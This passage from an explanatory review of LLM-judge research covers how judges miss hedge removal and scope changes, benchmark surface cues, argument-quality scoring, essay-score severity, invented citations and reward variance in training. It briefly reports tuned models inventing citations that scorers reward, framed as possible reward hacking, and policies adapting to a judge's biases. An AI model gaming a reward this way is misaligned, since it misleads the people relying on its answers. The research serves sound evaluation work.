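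If two sentences in the health care argument were slightly exaggerated instead of false, a judge with these rates would often produce a tie. Suppose the judge checks each sentence separately, gives the same verdicts on the 30 shared sentences, and responds to the two exaggerations independently. With an R of .319, it would change its verdict on at least one of the two 54% of the time (1 − .681²), compared with 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge that detects 80% of plainly false sentences would catch at least one of two 96% of the time.

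The average response also depended on the type of edit:

| Edit | Type | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Dropping a condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
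| Removing a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |

The judges missed about four in five edits that removed a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". The gap between scope and strength edits was .121, with an interval of .052 to .189 from resampling the original sentences. The gap had the same sign for all seven judges, although it was only .003 for Llama 4 Scout.

The researchers had predicted this gap before running the test, reasoning that a deleted hedge or condition leaves no word for the judge to react to. The results fit that explanation badly. The judges responded to dropped conditions more often than to two of the scope edits, and they mostly missed added intensifiers, which are visible in the text. The researchers acknowledge that another way of grouping the edits fits the results slightly better than grouping them by scope and strength.

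The differences between edits are a reason to report each type separately, whatever the best grouping is. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, used more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence to train a model that gives each claim in a scientific paper a single overstatement score. Such a model could do well on average by catching widened quantifiers while still missing most deleted hedges.

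### How far the result goes

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* states in its abstract and conclusion that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body of the paper lists this experiment as not yet run. Such an effect would explain an earlier finding that asking models for accuracy makes their summaries overgeneralise more, since a model asked for accuracy might narrow its claims but drop its hedges. The researchers also planned to test panels of judges, repeated votes and a finer grading scale but did not, so the study can't show whether these common remedies raise R.

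The judges were mostly small or cheap models, and none was its developer's strongest. R ranged from .093 to .561 across these models, so the choice of model matters, and the average of .319 is weak evidence of how well the best judges of late 2026 perform.

A judge might also detect an exaggeration but return the same verdict because its grades are too coarse to show the difference. GLM-4.7 Flash, for example, used its grades so unevenly that they provided only two usable cut-offs. There is some evidence that judges' scores omit information present in their internal activations. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two judges' activations to predict expert ratings of news summaries. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. On consistency with the source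 article, the criterion closest to groundedness, Krippendorff's alpha rose from .53 to .69 with the probes for Qwen 3.5 but fell from .64 to .56 for Gemma 3. Some of the gains may also come from the probes learning how experts use the five-point scale, which would raise alpha without ranking the summaries more accurately.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, found a similar gap in 22 open models. A probe could partly recover the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim, while the models' stated grades were no better than chance. But the signal came largely from wording and did not carry over to other medical topics. It may reflect how weakly supported claims are usually phrased, which would not help identify a weakly supported claim written in confident language.

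Excluding some of the control edits probably makes the judges look better than they are. Of the five types of harmless edit, the researchers dropped the two that lengthened a sentence, because the annotators disagreed about them too often. For instance, one annotator thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it. Earlier research had shown that length sways judges, so S might well have been lower with these edits included. The researchers would then have needed stricter cut-offs to keep S above .90, and R would have fallen.

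### Letting the judge see the original

In that study the judges graded sentences, and the researchers compared the grades afterwards. Judges do much better when they see both versions and have to say whether the meaning is the same. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 short passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judges saw the original beside the altered passage. In a second test, a language model had also reworded everything except the altered sentence. A third test used the same reworded passages but told the judge to check a list of features, including qualifications, frequency and scope. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved:

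| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected 84% of the planted changes when it saw both versions and nothing else had changed. In the August study, the same model responded to only 24.5% of the edits when it graded sentences. The edits and instructions also differed between the two tests, so this large gap can't be attributed entirely to seeing both versions.

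The advantage shrank when the rest of the passage also changed, as it usually does when a judge compares two drafts. One of DeepSeek's explanations suggests that it sometimes noticed a change but accepted it. The original passage said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said "always". The judge approved the reworded passage and described this as a minor shift. The checklist made the standard clearer and stricter, and with it the judge rejected the same passage, citing the change in frequency.

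However, the checklist results probably overstate the judges' ability. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible second change of meaning in 20 of them, so a judge may have rejected a passage for a reason other than the planted change. The only harmless edit in the test was an added heading, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage, including faithful ones, would have scored just as well. The experiment therefore measured R with almost no check on S.

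Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini 240 pairs of texts, each in both orders, and asked which text expressed more certainty. Its answers had a rank correlation of .47 with the average human answer, compared with .34 for a typical individual annotator. Older classifiers that scored one text at a time gave nearly every text a high score, so their scores could do little to distinguish fairly certain texts from very certain ones.

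The annotators in that study agreed only weakly (an alpha of about .25), whereas those in the August study agreed on 85% of pairs. The August edits were designed to change one thing, while a model's paraphrase may soften one phrase and strengthen another. For many real paraphrases, it may not be clear which text is more certain, and missing a difference that people don't agree on shouldn't count against a judge.

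Direct comparison also needs an earlier version of each sentence that is known to be sound, which a judge checking a new argument against ten articles doesn't have. The nearest substitute is to show the judge the relevant source passage beside the claim and ask whether the claim covers more cases or expresses more certainty than the passage does.

### Surface cues in judge benchmarks

Judges that miss most small exaggerations can still do well on standard benchmarks. These benchmarks usually contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and a judge's score is how often it agrees with the labels. The two answers may differ in length, layout, style and content, so a judge can often pick the right one without noticing small differences in what the answers claim.

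To find out how much such differences give away, the researchers behind *A Judge Should Know What Changed* trained simple classifiers on the text of the answers. One used only length, another used counts of things such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of letters. None of them saw the evidence. When they compared two answers, the best classifier reproduced this share of the labels, where guessing would reproduce 50%:

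| Benchmark | Labels reproduced |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

This range, 55% to 67%, applies to four public benchmarks, although the abstract says five. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates each answer separately, so it has no pairs to compare.

Cues such as length are hard to remove from a benchmark. RewardBench limited the length of the better answers so that a judge could not succeed by preferring long ones. As a result, the better answer is usually shorter, and a judge that always chooses the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench is more resistant to such cues because it presents every pair in several styles.

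These figures show that agreement with the labels is weak evidence that a judge can detect small differences. Suppose that in 80 out of 100 pairs the better answer is also obviously more complete, and in the other 20 the only difference is a missing hedge. A judge that gets all the obvious pairs right and guesses on the rest will agree with about 90% of the labels, even though it cannot detect a missing hedge. The figures do not show that LLM judges actually rely on answer length or short letter sequences, or that the labels are wrong. People who voted for longer answers in MT-Bench may have had good reasons, and short letter sequences carry some information about content.

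Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, found a similar gap with newer judges on a different task. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash decided whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, and were right 96–98% of the time. Harmless edits changed fewer than 1% of their verdicts. But when another model edited items that should pass so that they should fail, the judges changed their verdict in only 41–68% of cases.

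Some of those misses may have occurred because the alterations were too slight to justify a new verdict. DeepSeek's rate was 49% when one model made the alterations and 68% when another did. MAWILE used a separate model to check the alterations, whereas the August study used people. Even so, 96–98% accuracy on ordinary solutions did not guarantee similar accuracy on altered ones.

A benchmark can reveal the problem if it reports the judge's score next to that of a classifier that uses only surface features and ignores meaning. On MT-Bench, for example, a judge that agrees with 70% of the votes is only about three percentage points ahead of such a classifier. Pairs that differ by a single small edit are a more direct test, because they leave the judge few other cues.

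### Training judges on minimally different pairs

The same kind of pair can also help train a judge. In an ordinary training set, the supported and unsupported answers come from different questions and differ in many ways. If the unsupported answers are longer, a model can learn to reject long answers. When the two answers in a pair share the question, style and length, only the unsupported detail explains their labels.

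In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026), Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues built such pairs automatically. For each answer that already had a yes-or-no label, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second answer to the same question that should receive the opposite label. The researchers kept a pair only if DeepSeek-R1, comparing the two answers in both orders, chose the intended one both times. They then trained a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on both the single answers and the pairs, with a separate version for each of six criteria. In use, the judge sees only one answer at a time.

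One criterion was hallucination, which here means that an answer contains details its source does not support. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which are close to accuracy when the two labels are equally common, as they were in these datasets:

| Training | Hallucination | Average of six criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| Single answers only | 94.9 | 87.9 |
| Pairs only | 90.8 | 75.9 |
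| Two separately trained models, merged | 90.9 | 86.6 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 99.6 | 90.4 |

Adding the pairs reduced the errors on hallucination from about five in 100 to fewer than one. Without special training, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.0 on the same test and GPT 5.6 scored 87.5, so a small judge trained for one task beat much larger general ones. The hallucination set had only 792 training examples from single answers and 746 from pairs.

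It is less clear that the small differences within pairs caused the gain. Adding the pairs nearly doubled the number of training examples, and the study did not compare them with an equal number of pairs that differ in many ways. The researchers also trained each version only once. The reported variation comes from running the same trained judge repeatedly, so it does not show how much a second training run would differ. The pairs were not always minimal either. In the worked example, one answer gives advice on picking pockets and the other is a polite refusal with almost entirely different wording.

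The test was also easier than a test of resolution, because the judge had to label separate answers from HaluEval, a 2023 collection, as hallucinated or not. The judge may have scored 99.6 because it had learned to check details against the source, or because hallucinated answers in this collection share some feature that is easy to learn. To find out which, the researchers would need to test the judge on pairs with human-confirmed scope and strength edits and report both S and R.

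Zangooei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, extending the method to graded scales by writing pairs that sit one level apart, so that the training data includes examples at every boundary. For groundedness, the pairs could include a fair summary of a study and the same summary without its "may", since the seven judges missed that edit most often. People would need to confirm at least some of these pairs, because a model that treats a lost hedge as unimportant would discard the examples the judge most needs.

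## Scoring the quality of an argument

Groundedness concerns single statements, but the quality of an argument also depends on how its statements work together and how it answers the other side. Many researchers who score quality use a scheme that Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. It has 14 dimensions in three groups, plus overall quality as the fifteenth:

| Group | Main dimension | Its parts |
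|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical | Reasonableness | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

The local dimensions concern the argument's own premises. Dhole and colleagues told their judge that a premise is acceptable if it deserves belief and relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion, and that the premises are sufficient if together they support the conclusion well enough. The global dimensions concern the wider debate. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) says they cover whether the audience would accept the argument, whether it advances the discussion and whether it rebuts counter-arguments.

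The five rhetorical parts depend mostly on presentation. A writer can improve an argument's clarity, arrangement or emotional appeal without learning more about the topic. The local dimensions depend on evidence, but only acceptability depends directly on whether the premises are true. Relevance and sufficiency depend on what the premises would prove if they were true.

An argument for universal health care might read: "Universal coverage would have saved 400,000 lives in the pandemic. No government should let people die because they lack insurance. The United States should therefore adopt universal health care." If the source gives 212,000 lives, as in the earlier example, the 400,000 figure is false but still relevant, and it seems to support the conclusion better than the true one. It probably also increases the argument's emotional appeal, without changing its clarity or arrangement.

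Acceptability should fall, but it may not, because the definition also lets a rater accept a premise if they "see no reason for not believing that it may be true". A rater without the source has no reason to doubt the figure of 400,000. Even if a rater checks the figure and lowers acceptability from 3 to 1 on the usual three-point scale, the average would fall only to 2.86 with the other 13 dimensions still at 3.

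*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on language models that took a Polish legal exam. The examining committee found their style and language exceptionally good, although the models often cited laws that don't exist or misapplied real ones.

### Agreement with experts

The usual test of a quality judge is a corpus of 320 posts from debate websites, 20 on each of 16 controversial topics. Three experts scored every post that they regarded as an argument on all 15 dimensions. Dhole and colleagues compared several raters with these experts in 2024, using Krippendorff's alpha:

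| Rater | Overall quality | Average of the other 14 | Local acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | .43 | .36 | .49 |
| PaLM 2, one dimension at a time | .29 | .42 | .59 |
| GPT-3.5, one dimension at a time | .02 | .25 | .43 |
| GPT-3.5, all dimensions in one reply | .16 | .18 | .19 |
| GPT-3.5, average of three orderings | .35 | .34 | .44 |
| GPT-4o, average of three orderings | .48 | .48 | .45 |

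The results for rating one dimension at a time come from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024). In the last two rows, the judge rated all 15 dimensions in each reply, and the researchers averaged the ratings from three replies that listed the dimensions in different orders.

GPT-4o agreed with the experts on overall quality slightly more than the crowd workers did. On local acceptability, the dimension closest to whether the premises are true, it agreed slightly less than the crowd workers and clearly less than the older PaLM 2. The posts came without source documents, so the experts could judge only whether a premise was believable.

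The order of the dimensions in the prompt mattered a lot. GPT-4o's alpha for overall quality was .35, .50 and .46 under three different orderings, a range three times as wide as its lead over the crowd. Averaging across the three orderings gave an alpha of .48, slightly below the best single ordering, but nobody knows in advance which ordering will be best. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered the averaged alpha to .45 for overall quality and from .53 to .18 for global sufficiency.

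In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), agreement among the three experts ranged from .26 for emotional appeal to .51 for overall quality. Experts in general would probably agree less, because the researchers chose these three from a group of seven for how well they agreed in a pilot study.

A judge could score higher than GPT-4o's .48 even though the experts disagree, because each expert's ratings include personal quirks that a better judge wouldn't share. If alpha behaves like a correlation, a judge that returned exactly the view the experts share would reach about .71 against a single expert (√.51) and .87 against the average of all three. Disagreement among the experts therefore explains only part of GPT-4o's shortfall.

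Dhole and colleagues also had people rate 25 of the longer arguments in their own benchmark. GPT-4o's agreement with these raters (alpha) was .184 when it scored the argument alone. Agreement rose to .395 when the prompt included the documents and also asked for relevance and groundedness scores, and to .428 when GPT-4o had to score each document's relevance separately. Dhole and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra scores, but reading the documents may have helped just as much.

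Some of the gain may also be due to chance. Averaging three orderings raised the lowest figure from .184 to .317 without any documents, and the highest only from .428 to .445. A correlation based on 25 items has a standard error of nearly .2, so this result justifies little more than running a larger test.

### Later judges

Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open models, mostly from 2024, on 13,952 pairwise comparisons of arguments. For each pair, one crowd worker had said which argument was better on logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality. The researchers turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ so that

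P(argument i beats argument j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument that beats another three times out of four thus has three times its strength. The best judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the crowd workers at a Cohen's kappa of .493, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its ranking correlated with the human ranking at .33 to .48, depending on the measure. Repeating the test changed fewer than 8% of the models' verdicts, so randomness was not the main problem. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed.

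Newer models did worse on a criterion closer to factual support. In the 2025 Touché competition, annotators marked whether replies in simulated debates met four standards of good conversation. One standard, Quality, covers whether a reply is true and supported by evidence. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analysed six judges, five of them models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six judges' F1 scores on Quality were between .21 and .29, while the organisers' baseline, which apparently passed every reply, scored .38.

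The judges performed worse than their F1 scores suggest. About 24% of all replies met the Quality standard, but only 15–18% of the replies that the judges passed did, so a reply that one of these judges passed was less likely than average to meet the standard. The judges also tended to agree with each other, especially when they came from the same company, so agreement among a panel of them would have been falsely reassuring.

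One cause may be a preference for fluent writing. The annotators passed every reply from the organisers' debating system on Quality, but only 2–31% of the six models' replies. The judges scored the models' replies higher.

Another possible cause is that the judges and annotators meant different things by Quality. In one exchange, the simulated user argued that the Earth is round, and the debating system agreed when it should have opposed the claim. The annotators failed the reply on all four standards, while all six judges passed it on all four. The reply contained no obvious falsehood, so the judges did not miss a factual error. Chehbouni and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

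### Whether there is a right order to find

Even experts who read the same text may use different standards. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from a Thai bar exam, in which three human examiners scored the same answer 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it left out the decisive legal provision, while the one who gave it 7 accepted the provision as implicit. Three language models scored the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, close to the human average of 5.3. Their agreement doesn't settle how much a missing provision should lower the score.

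Disagreement between human raters limits how closely any judge can match them. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a court. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, a kappa of .116. If they are typical, opinion on a pair splits on average no more unevenly than two to one, so even a judge that always chose the more popular argument would match a given graduate at most two-thirds of the time. With so few pairs, the graduates' agreement is also consistent with guessing.

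Some researchers conclude that a single score is the wrong target. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) is named for the view that disagreements between raters are information worth keeping. One dataset it describes adds ratings from 108 undergraduates, up to 10 for each argument, to the three experts' ratings of the 320 posts. With data like this, a judge could predict how raters' opinions would divide instead of returning one number.

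However, disagreement about style doesn't make every comparison a matter of taste. Suppose that a rater's overall score is a weighted sum of the dimensions,

Q = Σ wᵢqᵢ,

where qᵢ is the score on a dimension and wᵢ is how much the rater cares about it. If someone adds a false sentence that lowers acceptability and leaves everything else alone, Q falls for every rater who gives acceptability any weight. One rater may love emotional appeals and another may hate them, but both should prefer the clean version. The two health care arguments from the start are a pair of this kind, so there is a right order even though their exact scores are debatable.

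The weak point is the assumption that everything else stays the same. The figure of 400,000 lives may make an argument more moving, and a rater who cares mainly about persuasion could score the false version higher. That score may correctly predict what will persuade an audience, but it is wrong as a measure of how much reason the argument gives to believe its conclusion, because a false premise gives none. An overall score that mixes persuasiveness with reason to believe can therefore rise when a writer adds a falsehood. Reporting groundedness separately avoids this if the judge can detect the falsehood.

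### Legal arguments in a different order

Researchers can also test a language-model judge without knowing the right answer, by changing something that should not matter. Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups decided which side should win. Some of these set-ups used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

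The researchers then swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in the cases that paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. This changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. A small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning changed the most, and the large closed models changed 11–18%. Only eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, so a simple preference for whoever spoke first or last doesn't explain most of the changes.

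Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has a substantial effect beyond ordinary randomness, but that isn't clear for every judge. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. At that rate, two independent runs could disagree up to 14.7% of the time (2 × .92 × .08), which is more than the 11.2% of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, the same calculation gives at most 5.8%, but 18.1% of verdicts changed, so order probably mattered. The comparison is rough because adding arguments may make a model more or less consistent.

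The judges did respond somewhat to content. When GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 argued against itself, the version that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups. Most of the margins were small, with win rates between 51% and 68%.

The judges' preferences also differed from those of the law graduates. Both groups rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, but the judges consistently rated GPT-4o's the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked them last. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because the graduates agreed so little with each other. Some judges favoured the side that made more separate points, and others the side that made fewer, so a system trained to score well with one of these judges could learn to make more or fewer points depending on which judge its developers chose.

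### Severity and spillover in essay scores

One judge can be much stricter than another yet rank texts about equally well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between .47 and .56. On English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

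A judge's severity cancels out when it compares two texts, but it matters when scores are held to a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on one strict model's scores. Adjusting the model's scores with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. Severity can also change when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 had, so switching versions partway through a project would have made quality appear to fall sharply.

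Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judge agreed best with people, and found no reliable effect. The largest reversal between two judges was .029 on the agreement measure, below the .107 threshold for ruling out chance. The test could have missed reversals below that threshold, so it shows only that severity doesn't cause large ones.

Sunkavalli's figures also allow a rough estimate of resolution. Apart from differences in severity, a judge's consistent disagreement with the other judges about a particular essay has a standard deviation of about 59 points, and its repeated scores of the same essay have a standard deviation of about 43. The difference between single scores of two essays on the same topic therefore has a standard deviation of √(2(59² + 43²)), or about 103. By the earlier formula, a judge needs a true gap of about 70 points to order the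 two essays correctly 75% of the time. Averaging repeated scores would lower this to about 56 at best. The "true" gap here is the gap in the judges' shared opinion, so the estimate leaves out mistakes they all make, and their real resolution is probably worse.

A different problem is spillover, which educational researchers call the halo effect: a rater's general impression affects scores that should be separate. A judge that scores the prose of the short health care argument highly may also rate its premises as acceptable. One obvious falsehood can also lower the scores for clarity and arrangement. In both cases, the 15 scores contain less separate information than they seem to.

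Sunkavalli measured spillover as the correlation between sub-scores that remained after accounting for essay quality and judge severity. In his planned comparison, models seemed at least as prone to spillover as trained people, but the two groups scored different essays on different criteria. When he compared them on the same English essays, the models showed less spillover. On one set, the models' median correlation was .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59. He added this second comparison after seeing the first result, and he regards the question as open.

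Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved spillover in six cheaper models, from a median of .31 to .16. The older results with GPT-3.5 partly fit this. Its average agreement with the experts on the 14 dimensions was .25 when it rated one dimension at a time and .18 when it rated them all in one reply. But its agreement on overall quality was only .02 when it rated that alone, compared with .16 in the combined reply. This may be because overall quality is defined as a judgment that takes the other ratings into account, and a separate call doesn't include them. A reasonable compromise would be to score the dimensions separately and then give those scores to the judge when it rates overall quality.

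### Invented sources

Citations make a text look well supported, whether or not the sources exist. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how seven models responded to true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. Both real and invented citations increased the models' hallucination rates. The prestige of the publication venue made almost no difference. The study did not use the models to score texts, but it suggests that the mere presence of a citation affects how models respond.

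*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models that chose between answers to scientific questions. The human raters could open the cited sources, but the models could not. In 12,249 comparisons, the models favoured answers that cited a wider variety of sources, and this preference was about three to four times as strong as the human raters' preference. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, while the models showed no clear sign of doing so.

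These are correlations, so Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists directly. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles both made the models less likely to choose an answer, so the models were paying some attention to the references. However, all four models penalised wrong past years more than future years. Judges that were checking whether a reference could be real should have done the opposite, because a paper from the future can't exist.

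Rewarding answers for having more citations can favour models that invent sources more often. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored answers from models trained to follow instructions higher than answers from their untuned versions 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. The tuned models also invented far more of their citations. This scoring model was not an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much LLM judges rely on such features.

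The most direct test with LLM judges comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They took 500 factual questions and had a language model add invented studies, institutions and technical language to the wrong answers. The right answers had no such additions. The judges then chose between the two, first with an ordinary prompt, then with a warning about this bias, and finally by reviewing their own first verdict:

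| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning in the prompt | Reviewing its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .788 | .906 | .844 |
| gpt-oss-120b | .712 | .828 | .824 |
| Gemma 4 26B | .510 | .748 | .656 |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma did no better than chance. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges were right before the changes, so the table alone doesn't show how much the invented sources reduced accuracy. Another of their tests, on questions from the same collection, provides a rough control. They made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant, and Claude still chose correctly 99% of the time and Gemma 93%. The judges evidently knew most of the answers, so the invented sources probably caused much of the drop in accuracy.

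Detecting a fake citation does not ensure that a judge corrects its verdict. When Claude reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes, whereas the warning corrected 62. Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still decided that its verdict had been unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

The warning may be less useful than it appears from these figures. Every citation in the test was fake and came with a wrong answer, so a judge could improve its score by marking down every argument that cited a source. Such a judge would also mark down honest arguments with real citations.

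## What coarse scores do to a model trained on them

Dhole and colleagues warned that their results matter for anyone who uses language models in place of human preferences or to train other models. They did not train a model on their judges' scores, so the warning is an inference, though a reasonable one. The damage from coarse scores depends on whether they serve as preference labels, as rewards or as a way to choose answers for a model to imitate.

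### Preference pairs

In preference training, a judge picks one of two answers to each prompt as better, and the model being trained learns to make answers like the preferred one more likely. If the judge's ordering accuracy is p, a fraction 1 − p of the labels is wrong, mostly on pairs that are close in quality.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of arguments. In half of them the two arguments differ by two false sentences, and in the other half by 20. With ConQRet's single-score prompt, these differences lower the score by about .12 and .67. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of .15, the ordering formula gives about 143 wrong labels among the close pairs and fewer than one among the others. Overall, 86% of the labels are correct, but nearly all the errors are in the close pairs, which could have taught the policy to leave out a single invented statistic.

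Most judges also produce ties. If this one returns a tie whenever its two scores are less than .1 apart, the developer can break the ties at random, drop the tied pairs, or go further and keep only pairs whose scores differ by at least .3:

| Method | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Close pairs labelled correctly | Close pairs labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break ties at random | 1,000 | 15% | 347 | 153 |
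| Drop ties | 842 | 9% | 269 | 75 |
| Keep only wide gaps | 591 | 2% | 99 | 12 |

Among the close pairs, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 194 with either of the first two methods. Breaking ties at random therefore adds noise but, on average, no information, so dropping the ties is better.

Keeping only pairs with wide score gaps gives the cleanest labels, but the surplus of correct labels on close pairs falls to 87. The policy would learn a lot about avoiding 20 false sentences but little about avoiding two. This filter can also favour pairs that reflect the judge's biases. If the judge adds 0.2 to any argument written in a confident style, a pair that differs only in style is more likely to pass the filter than a pair that differs by two false sentences.

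### Reward variance

In reinforcement learning, each update makes the policy's high-scoring answers more likely and its low-scoring ones less likely.

Reward variance measures how far the scores spread. For one policy and one prompt, it is

V = the average of (r − r̄)² over the answers that the policy is likely to write,

where r is an answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance makes training slow. The time T needed to raise the average quality of the answers by a given amount satisfies

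T ≥ C · V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. C depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of an answer, how strongly the training method holds the policy near its starting point, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies it by 10.

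The proof builds on an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is close to zero when reward variance is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also show that a gradient this small cannot grow quickly, which rules out a slow start followed by rapid progress.

The limit applies even to a judge that ranks every answer correctly. If it scores four arguments .901, .902, .903 and .904 in the right order, its ordering accuracy is perfect but its rewards have almost no variance. Razin and colleagues study a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer. They prove that for any starting policy of this kind, some perfectly accurate scoring rule makes improvement arbitrarily slow, while another rule that misorders almost every pair makes it fast. The inaccurate rule is fast because it scores one excellent answer much higher than all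 the others.

The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. It also assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

### Experiments with accurate and inaccurate rewards

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality. A reward model is a model trained to score answers. They then trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing collection. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the variance and accuracy were:

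| Source of rewards | Reward variance | Ordering accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | .630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | .616 | 65.6% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | .555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | .438 | 61.6% |
| Trained on 0% own answers | .314 | 58.7% |
| True scores, squeezed | .111 | 100% |
| True scores | .256 | 100% |

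Training on the squeezed scores improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of those reward models even worked better than the true scores.

Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at .83 with reward variance and at −.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was highest, at .94, with the average of variance and accuracy. Six models are very few, and the squeezed one was designed to have perfect accuracy and minimal variance, which probably explains much of the negative correlation. The experiment shows that accuracy alone is not enough, but not that accuracy is harmful.

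Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levels off sooner and may then fall. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

Multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold but also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern.

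Accuracy and finer scores can also go together. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that checked whether an answer to a science question met each item in a list of criteria. One was a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which gave a probability for each item. The other was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a yes-or-no verdict. On a fixed set of answers, the probe agreed better with GPT-4o's labels (macro-F1 of .835 versus .609). Training with the probe also raised the policy's average score from .232 to .643, compared with .594 for the policy trained with the larger model. Because the probe was both more accurate and finer, the result doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

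### Rewards standardised within a group

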